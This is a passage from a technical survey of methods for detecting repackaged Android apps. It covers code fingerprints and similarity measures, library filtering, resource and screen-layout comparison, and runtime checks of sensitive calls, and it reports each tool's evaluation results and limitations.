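Most of the figures so far depend on a measure of how much code two apps share. Re-signing alone changes an app's file, so researchers reduce each app to a *fingerprint*, a much smaller summary that should change only slightly after a small edit. Of the 57 approaches Li and colleagues reviewed, 42 calculated a similarity score between apps. They differ mainly in what the fingerprint keeps, which determines the edits it can tolerate.

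### Comparing sequences of instructions

Wu Zhou's DroidMOSS, the first of the two systems used to measure repackaging in app markets, compares apps by the instructions in their DEX bytecode. Each instruction has an *opcode*, which names an operation, and usually some *operands*, which specify what the operation applies to. For example, `add-int v0, v1, v2` adds the numbers in `v1` and `v2` and puts the result in `v0`. DroidMOSS keeps the `add-int` and ignores the rest, so a copy that stores its numbers in different places still matches.

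DroidMOSS applies *fuzzy hashing* to an app's opcode sequence. It cuts the sequence into pieces, hashes each piece separately and joins the short results. The instructions determine where the cuts fall. If someone inserts an instruction, the piece around it gets a new hash, but the later cuts still fall between the same instructions, so the later pieces keep their hashes. An ordinary hash of the whole sequence would change completely if a repackager altered one instruction.

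DroidMOSS then calculates the *edit distance* between two fingerprints, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Suppose two apps have the fingerprints `K7QMB2XA` and `K7QRB2XA`. Replacing the M with an R makes them identical, so the edit distance is 1. Dividing this distance by the fingerprint length of 8 gives 0.125, and subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of 87.5%.

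This works well for small changes. But the edit distance is at least the difference in length between the two fingerprints, so a copy that contains the whole original still gets a low score if its payload is very large. Some payloads in the piggybacking study's 950 pairs are larger than the app that carries them.

Juxtapp, which Hanna and colleagues published in 2012, also uses opcodes but mostly ignores their order. It takes every run of $k$ consecutive opcodes within a method, known as a *k-gram*. If $k$ is 3 and a method has the opcodes A B C D E, the k-grams are ABC, BCD and CDE. Juxtapp hashes each k-gram to a position in a long row of bits and sets that bit to 1. This row, called a *bit vector*, records which k-grams the app contains. Two bit vectors can be compared very quickly, and moving a method to another part of the app doesn't change the app's vector.

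To compare the vectors, Juxtapp uses the *Jaccard index*, the number of items two sets have in common divided by the number of items that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X\cup Y|}$$

Thirteen of the 42 similarity-based approaches used the Jaccard index, more than any other standard measure. Suppose a method has 1,000 instructions, $k$ is 5, and every k-gram is different. Inserting one instruction in the middle removes four k-grams and creates five new ones. The two versions share 992 of 1,001 k-grams, so their Jaccard index is 0.99.

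A repackager could defeat the index by inserting a harmless instruction after every fourth one. This would leave no run of five intact, and the index would fall to almost zero. Crussell, Gibler and Chen, in *Attack of the Clones* (2012), raise this objection to any method that compares instruction streams, and they designed their tool, DNADroid, to avoid it.

### Comparing the structure of methods

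DNADroid compares how the statements in a method depend on each other. Take these three lines:

```
1  discount = price / 10
2  postage  = weight * 3
3  total    = price - discount + postage
```

Line 3 uses the results of lines 1 and 2, which don't depend on each other. In a *data-dependence graph*, each statement is a node, and an edge joins two statements if one uses a value that the other produces. Swapping lines 1 and 2 or renaming the variables leaves the graph unchanged. Inserting a useless fourth statement adds a node, but the larger graph still contains the original.

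DNADroid therefore searches for the graph of a method in one app inside the graphs of methods in the other. This problem, *subgraph isomorphism*, can take impractically long on large graphs. It's usually manageable here because most methods are fairly short and a node can only match another of the same type, such as a calculation or a method call.

To save time, DNADroid first discards known library code and any method with fewer than ten nodes, since methods that small often match by chance. It also skips pairs of methods whose mix of statement types is too different, because a method full of calls is unlikely to match one that has none. Together, these filters remove about 90% of the comparisons. Only the statement-type filter could plausibly exclude a real copy, so Crussell and colleagues reran 250 pairs of apps without it, and the scores barely changed.

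If $|f|$ is the number of nodes in a method $f$ of app A, and $|m(f)|$ is the number matched by its best counterpart in app B, the share of A found in B is

$$\text{sim}_A(B)=\frac{\sum_{f\in A}|m(f)|}{\sum_{f\in A}|f|}$$

DNADroid calculates this in both directions and treats the apps as clones if the higher figure is at least 70% and they are signed with different keys. Using the higher figure prevents a large payload in the copy from hiding the match.

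Crussell and colleagues collected 75,000 free apps from 13 markets. They reasoned that a copy must appear in the same searches as the original to attract downloads, so they used a search engine to find apps with similar names, descriptions and other details. They then picked 9,400 of the candidate pairs at random. DNADroid identified 191 pairs as clones, 103 of them with scores above 90%, and at least 141 apps had been copied. The researchers checked these results by looking at the apps' screens, or running the apps if the screens differed, and found no false alarms.

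The DNADroid researchers did this checking themselves, and they couldn't count the clones that the tool missed. A copy with a translated name and description might never become a candidate, even though translation doesn't affect the dependence graph. In 30 pairs, each app's code matched the other's completely. In the few of these pairs that the researchers examined by hand, the apps differed only in the language of their text.

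Crussell and colleagues also ran Androguard, an existing analysis tool, on the 191 pairs. It crashed on 24 and gave very low scores to another 10, so it missed 18% of the pairs. But DNADroid had selected all these pairs, so the test couldn't reveal clones that Androguard would catch and DNADroid would miss.

Chen, Liu and Zhang (2014) wanted a fingerprint that also reflected a method's structure but was much faster to compare. They started from the *control-flow graph*, in which each node is a block of instructions that always run one after another, and arrows lead to the blocks that may run next. They gave each block three coordinates: its place in the sequence, the number of arrows leaving it, and the number of loops it sits inside. The method's *centroid* is the average of its blocks' coordinates, with blocks that contain more instructions counting for more.

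Using only the first coordinate for simplicity, suppose a method has three blocks at positions 1, 2 and 3, containing two, four and two instructions. The average position, weighted by instruction count, is 2.0. Adding one instruction to the last block moves it to about 2.1. Small edits usually move the centroid only slightly, so a copied method should have a centroid close to the original's. A computer can sort the centroids and compare only the nearest ones, which is far quicker than matching graphs.

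The drawback is that very different methods can have similar centroids, just as very different sets of numbers can have the same average. Li and colleagues note that graphs with fewer than four nodes produce many false matches. The risk is lower for whole apps because many methods have to match at once. Chen, Liu and Zhang found no mistakes in a random sample of 359 of the thousands of apps their system flagged as clones. If their judgements were correct, the share of false alarms among all the flagged apps was probably below 1%. The sample doesn't show how many clones the system missed. MassVet, a later system for finding malicious copies, also uses centroids.

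### Turning matches into a score

After matching the methods in two apps, a tool must turn the matches into a score. To build the RePack benchmark, Li and colleagues sorted methods into four groups. A method's *signature* here means its name and the types of data it takes and returns, and is unrelated to app signing.

- *Identical* ($I$) methods have the same signature and contents in both apps.
- *Similar* ($S$) methods have the same signature but different contents.
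- *Deleted* ($D$) methods appear only in the older app.
- *New* ($N$) methods appear only in the later one.

As in the piggybacking study, the score is the share of unchanged methods in either the older or the later app, whichever is higher:

$$\text{similarity}=\max\left(\frac{I}{I+S+D},\ \frac{I}{I+S+N}\right)$$

To speed up the comparison, Li and colleagues turned each method's contents into a string of letters, with one letter for each type of statement. They ignored variable names, so renaming variables doesn't change the score.

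Suppose an original has 1,000 methods. A repackager alters one of them to start a payload and adds 3,000 new methods, so $I=999$, $S=1$, $D=0$ and $N=3{,}000$. The two shares are 999/1,000 and 999/4,000, and the RePack score is the higher one, 0.999. The Jaccard index counts the old and new versions of the altered method as two items, so the apps share 999 of 4,001 methods and the index is only about 0.25. With a threshold of 80%, only the RePack score would identify the copy.

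The RePack score has the opposite weakness when one app is very small. For example, suppose an app has 100 methods, 90 of which come from an advertising kit. Compared with an unrelated game of 4,000 methods that includes the same kit, it would score 0.90, because 90% of the small app is also in the game. The Jaccard index would be about 0.02. Because the RePack score can detect a small original inside a large copy, it can also be high for otherwise unrelated apps that share a library.

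### Comparing millions of apps

Google Play had over 3 million apps when Li and colleagues wrote their review. That makes about 4.5 trillion possible pairs:

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000\times 2{,}999{,}999}{2}\approx 4.5\times10^{12}$$

Li and colleagues assumed, optimistically, that each comparison would take one millisecond and that a computer could run 100 at a time. At that rate, the total would be about 520 days, though they put it at several months. DNADroid, which compared 0.71 pairs a minute on a cluster of four machines, would need about 12 million years.

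Once a store has checked its catalogue, it only needs to compare each new upload with the existing apps, which is much easier. At one millisecond per comparison, 100 threads could check an upload against 3 million apps in 30 seconds. DNADroid would still take eight years. Any slow but careful method needs a quick way to choose which pairs to examine.

Li and colleagues had the same problem with RePack, since AndroZoo then contained more than 5 million apps. They used a clustering algorithm to group apps with similar class names, permissions and declared events, and then compared only apps in the same group. The comparisons still took about a month. Grouping may also have left some copies out of the benchmark, because a copy whose class names had all changed could end up in a different group from its original.

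#### AnDarwin: clustering the code

AnDarwin uses two rounds of clustering instead of comparing every pair of apps. Crussell, Gibler and Chen, in *AnDarwin* (2013), tested it on 265,359 apps from 17 markets, which form about 35 billion pairs. Like DNADroid, AnDarwin uses data-dependence graphs, but it doesn't match them node by node.

AnDarwin splits each method's graph into its unconnected parts and counts the statements of each of 20 types in each part. A part with five calculations and three method calls, for example, becomes a list of 20 numbers with a 5 and a 3 in the relevant places. The 265,359 apps produced about 90 million lists, of which about 4.8 million were distinct.

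In the first round, AnDarwin groups nearly identical lists using *locality-sensitive hashing*. Unlike an ordinary hash function, a locality-sensitive one is likely to give similar inputs the same value, so the program only has to look for near matches among lists that share a value. Each group becomes a *feature*, and AnDarwin describes an app by the set of features it contains.

In the second round, AnDarwin uses *MinHash* to find apps with similar feature sets. In effect, MinHash shuffles all the features into a random order and records the first one that each app contains. For any two apps, the earliest feature that appears in either one is equally likely to be any member of their combined set. The apps' recorded features match exactly when both apps contain that earliest feature, so the probability of a match equals their Jaccard index. After many shuffles, each app has a short list of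 recorded features, and apps whose lists largely agree are probably similar. AnDarwin can then group these lists with locality-sensitive hashing again.

Extracting the features took 4.47 days with 75 threads, but AnDarwin only has to do this once for each app. The rest of the search took less than ten hours. It found 28,495 clusters containing 150,846 apps, and at least 4,295 apps had been cloned. Far fewer apps were cloned than clustered because many clusters contained only one developer's work. For instance, some developers had published near-identical weather apps for different cities, and one cluster consisted of 109 mobile banking apps.

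To check AnDarwin's results, Crussell and colleagues chose 6,000 clusters at random, picked one app from each and used DNADroid to compare it with the others in its cluster. They counted a cluster as correct if at least 70% of these comparisons gave a score above 50%, and 3.72% of the clusters failed. This is reassuring about AnDarwin's shortcuts, but the same team built both tools on the same kind of graph, so they may make some of the same mistakes. The team didn't estimate how many clones AnDarwin missed, because nobody knew the true number in such a large collection.

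A Jaccard index works badly for copies with a lot of added code, so AnDarwin has a second search. It lists the apps that contain each feature, then looks for features with nearly identical lists. If 40 unusual features all occur in the same three apps, those apps probably share a block of code, however much other code they contain. This search found 11,848 clusters, but DNADroid couldn't verify them because it scores whole apps.

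#### PiggyApp: separating the main module

Zhou's PiggyApp tries to exclude added code before comparing apps. It splits each app into modules of closely connected classes and fingerprints only the main one. This makes sense because repackagers usually attach a payload with very few calls, as the later study of 950 pairs confirmed. If the split is correct, the original and the copy should have almost the same main module, however large the payload is.

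PiggyApp describes the main module by features such as the Android functions it calls and the permissions it uses. The distance between two modules is one minus the Jaccard index of their features. To search quickly, PiggyApp arranges the apps in a *vantage-point tree*. It picks one app as a vantage point, measures the distance from it to every other app, and divides the others into a near group and a far group. It then repeats this within each new group.

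Suppose the near group contains every app within 0.5 of the vantage point. A new app is 0.9 from the vantage point, and the program is searching for apps within 0.2 of the new one. Any match must be at least 0.7 from the vantage point, because otherwise the route from the vantage point to the new app through the match would be shorter than the direct distance. The program therefore doesn't need to compare the new app with anything in the near group. With this approach, PiggyApp processed 84,767 apps, which form about 3.6 billion possible pairs, in under nine hours on one machine.

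The RePack score would not work in such a tree. A tiny app contained in two unrelated large apps scores 1 against both, so its distance from each would be zero, even though the large apps may be far from each other. The program could then skip groups that contain real matches. PiggyApp can use the Jaccard index without missing large payloads because it has already tried to remove them.

Crussell and colleagues point out that a repackager could interfere with this step by adding meaningless calls between the payload and the original code, making the two look like one module. They also think PiggyApp's features, such as permissions, are easier to change than the structure of methods. Nothing in Zhou's results suggests that repackagers were doing this in 2011, but they had little reason to before such detectors existed.

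#### WuKong: a rough check first

WuKong, which Wang and colleagues published in 2015, makes a quick comparison of all the apps and a slower one of those that look suspicious. The quick comparison uses the Android functions that an app calls. The slower one counts how often variables occur in different parts of the code. WuKong measures the difference between two lists of counts, $x$ and $y$, with a version of the Manhattan distance:

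$$d(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i |x_i-y_i|}{\sum_i (x_i+y_i)}$$

Suppose one app calls three Android functions 10, 4 and 0 times, and another calls them 9, 4 and 1 times. The differences add up to 2 and the counts to 28, so the distance is 2/28, or about 0.07. A third app with counts of 0, 1 and 20 would have a distance of 0.94 from the first. WuKong could discard that pair and run the detailed comparison only on the first two apps.

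The first step has to accept loose matches, because the second can remove a false match but can't recover a copy the first rejected. Adding a payload also increases the counts. If a copy called the same functions 10, 4 and 20 times, its distance from the original would be 20/48, or about 0.42, even though all the original calls remained.

None of these shortcuts helps if the original app is missing from the collection. AnDarwin can still group several copies of it together, but a single copy will look like any other app.

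### Removing common libraries

Libraries can make unrelated apps look similar or make a repackaged app look different from its original. Li, Bissyandé and colleagues (2015), in *An Investigation into the Use of Common Libraries in Android Apps*, give a real example of each error, using 80% similarity as the threshold for a match. Two unrelated apps were 86% similar because both included large libraries, including code from Adobe, but 0% similar without the libraries. In another case, a repackager had replaced one advertising kit with another, and the copy was only 47% similar to its original. That rose to 84% when the researchers ignored libraries.

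Swaps like the second one are common. Crussell and colleagues compared the libraries in their 141 cloned apps with those in the copies and found differences in 91 cases, all involving advertising kits. In one case, a copy of the download manager XWind Downloader on the Chinese market GoApk had a new signature and a different advertising kit. DNADroid, which ignores known libraries, still found 99.9% of the original's remaining code in the copy.

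Libraries make up much of a typical app's code. Li, Bissyandé and colleagues found a median share of 41% in a random sample of 10,000 apps, using a deliberately strict list of libraries. Wang and colleagues put the overall share at over 60%.

The simplest way to remove this code is to use a list of library names. To make one, Li, Bissyandé and colleagues searched about 1.5 million Google Play apps for package names that appeared in more than ten of them, then removed names that were too short or looked obfuscated. For each remaining name, they compared ten random pairs of apps that contained it. They accepted a package as a library if its code was at least 90% similar in two apps that were otherwise no more than 10% similar. Without the second condition, a game's own code could end up on the list, because a game and its repackaged copy also share packages.

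This procedure produced 1,113 libraries. Relaxing the limits to 60% and 40% increased the number to 5,509, but probably also let in code that wasn't from libraries. The researchers then removed the libraries on the strict list from 1,100 pairs of apps that had scored above 80%. The scores of 71 pairs fell below the threshold, and none of the ten they checked by hand was piggybacked. Among another 761 pairs that had scored below 50%, two rose above the threshold, and both were piggybacked. In this sample, removing libraries did more to prevent false matches than to reveal missed ones, though that may partly be because the strict list left many libraries in place.

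A repackager can get around a list of library names by borrowing a library's name or hiding a payload inside a real library. DNADroid therefore ignores a library only if both its name and the hash of its code match a known version. This keeps tampered libraries in the comparison, which is useful because many repackagers put their hooks in library code. But harmless changes also alter the hash, so libraries with those changes stay in the comparison too.

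AnDarwin filters out common code without needing a list. It ignores any feature that appears in more than 250 apps, on the assumption that such widespread code must come from a library or compiler. This removed only 4.3% of the features, but they were so common that the average number per app fell from 2,045 to 148 (averaged over apps that had any left). The filter left 34,175 apps, 13% of the collection, with no features, so AnDarwin couldn't compare them. The rule would also discard the code of an app copied more than 250 times, which is the kind of app a store would want to know about.

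### How reliable is library detection now?

Newer tools try to recognise a library from its code even if the names in that code have changed. They have become less reliable as Google's build tools have improved. When a developer prepares an app for release, a compiler called R8 can remove unused code (*shrinking*), rewrite the rest to run faster (*optimisation*) and replace meaningful names with short ones. An app that uses one feature of a large library may contain only a small, heavily altered part of it.

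Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection*, built a benchmark of 6,055 real apps and tested ten detectors on 946 of them. LibPecker had the best F1 for identifying libraries, at 60.15%, and Orlis had the worst, at 2.26%. LibHunter found the most libraries, with a recall of 81.79%, but its precision was only 39.07%.

The 60% figure overstates the tools' accuracy because five of them, including LibPecker and LibHunter, did not search the full database of over 13,000 library files. Checking every app against it would have taken some tools too long, so Gu and colleagues gave these five a shortlist containing all the correct answers, 100 other versions of the same libraries and 100 unrelated libraries. Among the three detectors that searched the full database, LibLOOM had the best F1, at 28.31%.

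Gu and colleagues found several reasons for the errors. Recall dropped sharply for tools such as LibPecker when shrinking had removed more than half the code. Tools also confused libraries with related names, such as `butterknife` and `butterknife-runtime`. No detector recognised libraries that contained only metadata for Kotlin, one of the main languages for Android apps.

A second study isolated the effect of R8. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Functional Modeling for Android Third-Party Library Detection*, compiled 200 open-source apps in four different ways and searched them for 46 libraries. The table gives the recall of three existing tools and their own, LibFan, for three of the four versions:

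| Detector | No changes | Shrinking only | Shrinking, optimisation and renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibPecker | 71.6% | 28.3% | 0.8% |
| LibScan | 82.9% | 42.4% | 8.9% |
| LibHunter | 89.2% | 66.6% | 38.3% |
| LibFan | 100% | 91.4% | 76.9% |

LibPecker, the best tool in Gu and colleagues' test, found almost nothing in the fully processed apps. R8's full mode helps explain the difference. Only 1,039 of the 5,876 projects behind the earlier benchmark used build tools recent enough to support it, while Fan and colleagues applied it to every app.

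Much of the problem comes from the denominator, as it did with the Jaccard index. Fan and colleagues found that on average only 16.7% of a library's methods remained after shrinking and optimisation, so a tool that matched all of them perfectly would still find only a sixth of the library. LibFan divides a library into groups of methods that work together and uses the score of the best-matching group, so missing features don't lower the score. It also uses a language model that the researchers trained on pairs of methods before and after R8 processed them. Its F1 on the fully processed apps was 81.3%, but fell to 47.6% when it also had to identify the right version.

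To find repackaged apps, a comparison tool must separate library code from the app's own code, but it doesn't have to identify the library or its version. Repackagers start from a finished APK, so a copy usually contains the original's libraries in their processed form. If the tool misses one of these, the measured similarity between the copy and the original goes up. Missing a library does more harm when a repackager has swapped advertising kits, or when two unrelated apps contain the same library. R8 may make the second case less common, because it keeps different parts of a library in different apps. Neither benchmark measures these effects on repackaging detection, so there is no good estimate of how often a library filter would now correct errors like the two that Li, Bissyandé and colleagues described in 2015.

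## What do resource files, screens and runtime behaviour add to code comparison?

A repackager can rewrite much of an app's code without the user noticing. Changing how the app looks is riskier, because people install the copy thinking it is a game or banking app they already know. In about 2014, researchers began to compare what users see, such as images, screen layouts and the routes between screens. Others ran the apps and compared their behaviour.

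Comparing appearance can also expose some fakes whose code is all new, perhaps including imitation banking apps like Bankun. The easiest way to imitate a bank's screens is to copy the images and layout files from its app, and those files would still match the originals.

### Counting identical files

The simplest of these methods counts the files that two APKs have in common. Zhauniarovich, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2014) reasoned in *FSquaDRA* that a malicious copy needs the original's images and other resources to keep the same "look and feel", even if the code changes. Android's original signing scheme stores a separate hash, or *digest*, for each file in an APK. According to the tool's accompanying notes, FSquaDRA calculates the Jaccard index of the two apps' sets of digests. It also reports whether the apps have the same certificate.

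Suppose an original app has 200 files. A repackager alters the manifest and `classes.dex` and adds 20 images for advertisements. The two apps share 198 of 222 distinct files, so the Jaccard index is 0.89. Obfuscating all the code would not lower the index further, because the code is in a single file that already counts as changed.

FSquaDRA compared every pair among 55,000 apps in 80 hours on a laptop. That is about 1.5 billion pairs, or more than 5,000 a second. At this rate, a store could check a new upload against 3 million apps in about ten minutes, while DNADroid would need eight years. The speed depends on the old signing scheme, which stores a digest for each file. If an app uses only the newer schemes, a tool has to compute the digests itself.

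The researchers tested FSquaDRA by comparing its scores with Androguard's code-based scores for randomly selected pairs of apps, and found a strong positive correlation. They used 2,200 pairs, according to *Improving the security of the Android ecosystem* (Zhauniarovich, 2014). This is limited evidence, because agreement between the scores doesn't show which pairs were really repackaged, and Androguard had missed some of the clones that DNADroid found.

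A test on known repackaged apps came two years later. Gadyatskaya, Lezza and Zhauniarovich (2016), in *Evaluation of Resource-based App Repackaging Detection in Android*, used a balanced set of more than 2,700 pairs. They found that existing tools set their thresholds too high, since even a very low share of identical files was reliable evidence of repackaging. They also got better results from the *overlap* score, which divides the number of shared files by the size of the smaller set:

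$$\text{overlap}(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}$$

If a copy keeps 190 of an original's 200 files and adds 300 of its own, the Jaccard index is 0.38 but the overlap is 0.95.

Gadyatskaya and colleagues raised the F1 to 0.9919 by using machine learning and treating each type of file separately. But half of the pairs in the test set were repackaged, far more than in a store. If precision and recall were equal in the test, about 0.8% of the pairs that weren't repackaged were wrongly flagged. With the same error rates, precision would be about 1% in a store where one pair in 10,000 is repackaged.

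Exact digests are also easy to defeat. Renaming an image does not change its digest, but a script could give every image a new digest by changing one pixel in each, and no user would see the difference.

### Comparing screen layouts

*DroidEagle* (Sun, Li and Lui, 2015) compares the structure of screens, which allows it to tolerate small changes. Android developers usually describe a screen in a layout file, which lists visible elements, such as buttons and text boxes, and the containers that arrange them. DroidEagle treats each layout as a tree, with containers as branches and visible elements as leaves. The *layout edit distance* is the fewest elements one must insert, delete or replace to turn one tree into the other. For example, removing the check box from a copy of Twitter's sign-in screen gives a distance of 1. DroidEagle ignores invisible elements, which a repackager could otherwise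 add to increase the distance.

To compare two apps, DroidEagle compares every layout in one with every layout in the other and keeps the lowest distance, so one matching screen is enough for the apps to match. This suits phishing apps, which may copy only a login screen, but two unrelated apps could also match because both contain a screen from the same advertising kit. Very small layouts also match by chance. When Sun and colleagues looked for copies of two apps among 500 legitimate ones, accuracy was poor for small layouts and rose to nearly 100% for large ones.

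Many games draw their own graphics and have few or no layout files. For these, DroidEagle compares images using a *perceptual hash*, which tolerates changes to less than a quarter of an image. This fallback is important because most of the original apps in Li's piggybacking study were games.

In their main test, Sun and colleagues took 500 apps from Google Play and searched for similar-looking ones among 99,626 apps from elsewhere. The search took about three hours and found 1,298 matches. Of these, 139 were among the 400 apps shared through cloud storage, and 1,159 were among the roughly 99,200 from third-party markets. Most of the matches from the markets were cracked games that gave away features the original charged for. Kaspersky's antivirus flagged only 25 of the 1,298 as malware.

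The results for the game *Angry Birds* show why a match needs further investigation. Sun and colleagues list nine matching apps, five of which carried the certificate of the game's developer, Rovio. One of those five had a layout distance of 2 because Rovio had added two pieces of text in an update. The other four apps had different certificates and all had a layout distance of 0, so the distance didn't distinguish between them. One contained the DroidKungFu trojan, which took full control of the phone and copied itself to a place where the user couldn't remove it. Two contained adware, and the antivirus product reported nothing in the last.

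DroidEagle also has a version that runs on the phone and checks each app at installation. It removes the leaves from each layout tree and hashes what remains, so changing a button's text doesn't change the hash. This took 0.8 seconds per app on a 2013 phone, compared with 61.8 seconds for fuzzy hashing of the code. In one test, a fake antivirus app had a layout with the same hash as one in the real Avast app.

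Removing the leaves can discard too much, however. The hash that Sun and colleagues report for a malware family called FakeMart begins `d41d8cd98f00b204e`, as does the MD5 hash of empty input, so apparently nothing was left of the layout. Any other layout without containers would have the same hash, whatever it looked like.

### Comparing routes between screens

*ViewDroid* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2014) compares how users move between an app's screens and ignores how each screen is laid out. Its *view graph* has a node for each screen and an arrow wherever the app can switch from one to another. An Android app normally opens a screen by calling a system function such as `startActivity`, so ViewDroid can find the arrows by searching the code for these calls. Inserting junk instructions or rearranging the code inside a method doesn't change the arrows.

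Unrelated apps can have graphs of the same shape, so ViewDroid also labels the nodes and arrows. Each screen's label is the set of Android functions that its code calls, and each arrow's label is the action that triggers the switch, such as a click. Screens can match only if their sets of functions have a Jaccard index above 0.5, and arrows only if they have the same trigger. If $m$ screens match, and the two apps have $n_A$ and $n_B$ screens, the score is

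$$\text{similarity}=\frac{m}{\min(n_A,n_B)}$$

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a sudoku game that has seven screens. A repackaged version added one screen for advertisements and four for social networking. If all seven original screens match, the score is 7/7, or 1, despite the additions.

To save time, ViewDroid skips any pair in which one graph is at least three times the size of the other. A repackager could easily avoid the comparison by adding unused screens, and 14 would be enough for the sudoku game.

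Zhang and colleagues tested ViewDroid on 10,311 popular Google Play apps in 20 categories. They compared 100 apps from each category with the others in it, a total of 573,872 pairs, and treated a score of 0.7 or more as a match. After running the matching apps and reading their code, they confirmed 542 pairs, involving 480 apps (4.7% of the collection), and rejected 129, so about 81% of the matches were correct. Advertising kits caused 112 of the false matches, because a kit's screens can make up most of a small app. Ignoring known kits would remove these, but that requires a list of libraries, as it does when comparing code.

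The 4.7% is an unreliable estimate of repackaging. It includes e-books and comics that different publishers had made with the same conversion tool. Zhang and colleagues counted these as correct matches because the apps share code and screens, although the publishers may not have unpacked each other's apps. Without the books and comics categories, the share falls to 3.8%. But the researchers compared only about a fifth of the possible pairs within each category, so they probably missed some copies.

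Zhang and colleagues also tried ViewDroid on 901 pairs of apps that another research group had labelled as repackaged. It missed 33 pairs, but they found that in 21 of those the two apps weren't copies of each other. Ten of the 21 were different apps containing the same malicious payload, which a code comparison might have matched. The other 12 misses were real errors, or 1.3% of all the pairs. The test left out apps with three screens or fewer, which are the hardest to compare this way.

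Zhang and colleagues applied 39 code obfuscation techniques, one at a time, to 100 apps, and 35 of the techniques left ViewDroid's average similarity score at 1.00. A technique that encrypted the app's classes reduced the score to zero, because ViewDroid still reads the code to find the screens.

An attacker could also alter the graph, for instance by adding a screen that immediately opens the next one. Zhang and colleagues thought that doing this often enough would take too much work and slow the app down. But *Resilient and Scalable Cloned App Detection using Forced Execution and Compression Trees* (2018) reports that later research had shown that attackers can obfuscate an interface's structure.

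### Comparing apps while they run

Even if an app's code is encrypted, the app has to decrypt it before the phone can run it. Running the app can therefore reveal behaviour that is hard to find in the file. Only a few of the 57 approaches that Li and colleagues reviewed run the app. SCSdroid recorded sequences of system calls (requests that an app makes to the operating system) and compared them with sequences from known malware families. Wu and colleagues compared apps' web traffic, and Kim and colleagues compared the Android functions that apps called while running.

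A later method grew out of an attempt to restrict what apps can do. In 2016 Jamrozik, von Styp-Rekowsky and Zeller proposed *sandbox mining*. They ran an app with an automatic testing tool and recorded its calls to *sensitive functions*, such as those that read contacts or find the phone's location. Afterwards, a sandbox blocked any sensitive call that hadn't occurred during testing. Bao, Le and Lo adapted the idea in 2018 to check repackaged apps. Their version works as follows:

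1. Add logging code to the original and the copy, so that each records its sensitive calls.
2. Run the original with a tool that taps buttons and enters text, and record the set of sensitive calls, $S_1$.
3. Run the copy in the same way and record its set, $S_2$.
4. Flag the copy as malicious if $S_2$ contains any call that is not in $S_1$, or in symbols, if $S_2\setminus S_1\neq\varnothing$.

Suppose a torch app makes one sensitive call, to switch on the camera's flash. A repackaged version makes the same call but also sends a text message. The set $S_2\setminus S_1$ contains the function for sending messages, so the method flags the copy. It would not flag a copy whose only change was a new icon.

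This method can be used only after someone has found the pair, perhaps by comparing code or screens, and knows which app is the original. It checks whether the copy does anything new, which a similarity score can't show. Hirudo's altered banking apps, for instance, should look almost identical to the originals in any comparison of code or screens.

### From 102 pairs to 4,076

Bao and colleagues tested the method on 102 pairs and assumed that every copy was malicious. With DroidBot, the best of the testing tools they tried, it flagged about two thirds of the copies. In a doctoral thesis, da Costa points out that their study had too few malware families and did not fully separate what running the apps contributed from what static analysis, which examines code without running it, contributed. This matters because a later study found that their static analysis tool alone could flag almost half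 of the copies.

*Scaling Up*, which da Costa and colleagues published in 2025, repeated the test with 4,076 pairs. Most of the initial pairs came from RePack, and the researchers added newer ones from the AndroMalPack collection. They ran each app three times with DroidBot, for three minutes each time, and cleared the simulated phone between runs. They counted a copy as malicious if at least two of VirusTotal's antivirus products flagged it, and excluded pairs whose original was also flagged.

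| Result | 102 pairs | 4,076 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious copies flagged | 63 | 1,175 |
| Malicious copies missed | 7 | 1,720 |
| Harmless copies flagged | 6 | 220 |
| Harmless copies not flagged | 26 | 961 |
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.54 almost entirely because recall dropped. The method wrongly flagged about 19% of harmless copies in both sets, but the share of malicious copies it caught fell by more than half. Requiring one, five or ten antivirus alarms instead of two barely changed F1.

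An F1 of 0.54 is lower than the 0.83 a program would have scored by flagging every copy without running anything, because 71% of the copies in the larger set were malicious. The method still did better than chance, flagging malicious copies at about twice the rate of harmless ones. But if only one copy in ten were malicious, the same error rates would reduce its precision from 0.84 to about 0.20.

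The results also cover only apps that the researchers could test. They started with 16,487 pairs but lost about 10,600 because the tools couldn't add logging code to the original app. More pairs failed later, and the researchers note that some malware deliberately crashes on simulated phones to avoid analysis. If that caused some of the failures, the test left out some of the malware that is hardest to catch.

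### Similar copies are harder to judge

The method did worst on copies that closely resembled their originals. The researchers measured how similar the code of each pair was and sorted the pairs into ten groups, leaving out the harmless copies that the method had correctly ignored. The table combines the ten groups into four:

| Average code similarity of the groups | Pairs | Classified correctly |
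|---|---|---|
| 0.42 to 0.68 | 354 | 76% |
| 0.80 to 0.91 | 669 | 47% |
| 0.95 to 0.97 | 317 | 37% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 1,723 | 27% |

This makes sense, because a repackager who changes little code has fewer opportunities to add a new sensitive call. This method is therefore most likely to miss malicious behaviour in the copies that are easiest to recognise by their code.

Similarity may not be the whole cause, though. The largest malware family in the set, an adware called gappusin, had a median similarity of 0.99, and the method missed 1,170 of the family's 1,337 samples (87.5%). If gappusin was hard to detect for some other reason, it would still have lowered the results for highly similar pairs, and the analysis doesn't separate these effects.

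Gappusin made up 46% of the malware in the larger set, while the set of 102 pairs contained only one Gappusin sample. Another adware family, revmob, was absent from the smaller set, and the method missed 92 of its 207 samples in the larger one. *Scaling Up* reports a recall of 0.72 without these two families, but the paper's counts give a recall of 0.66 and an F1 of 0.72. Either way, the two families explain much, but not all, of the drop from 0.90.

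### Why it missed gappusin and revmob

The researchers took apart 30 gappusin samples and compared them with the original apps. None of the samples requested a new permission. In one pair, 3,205 methods were identical, two had changed, and none had been added or removed.

In 29 of the 30 copies, the repackager had altered the same routine in the app's advertising code, which responds to system events. The change appears to make the copy download a different version of a file called `data.apk`. The original already downloaded and displayed advertisements, so the copy needed no new sensitive functions, and $S_2\setminus S_1$ was empty even though the source of the advertisements had changed.

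In 20 of the copies, the repackager had removed a method that made heavy use of *reflection*, a way for a program to look up and call functions by name while it runs. The researchers suggest that this simplified the download or helped the copy avoid antivirus products. The detection technique only looks for calls that the copy has gained, so it can't detect removed code.

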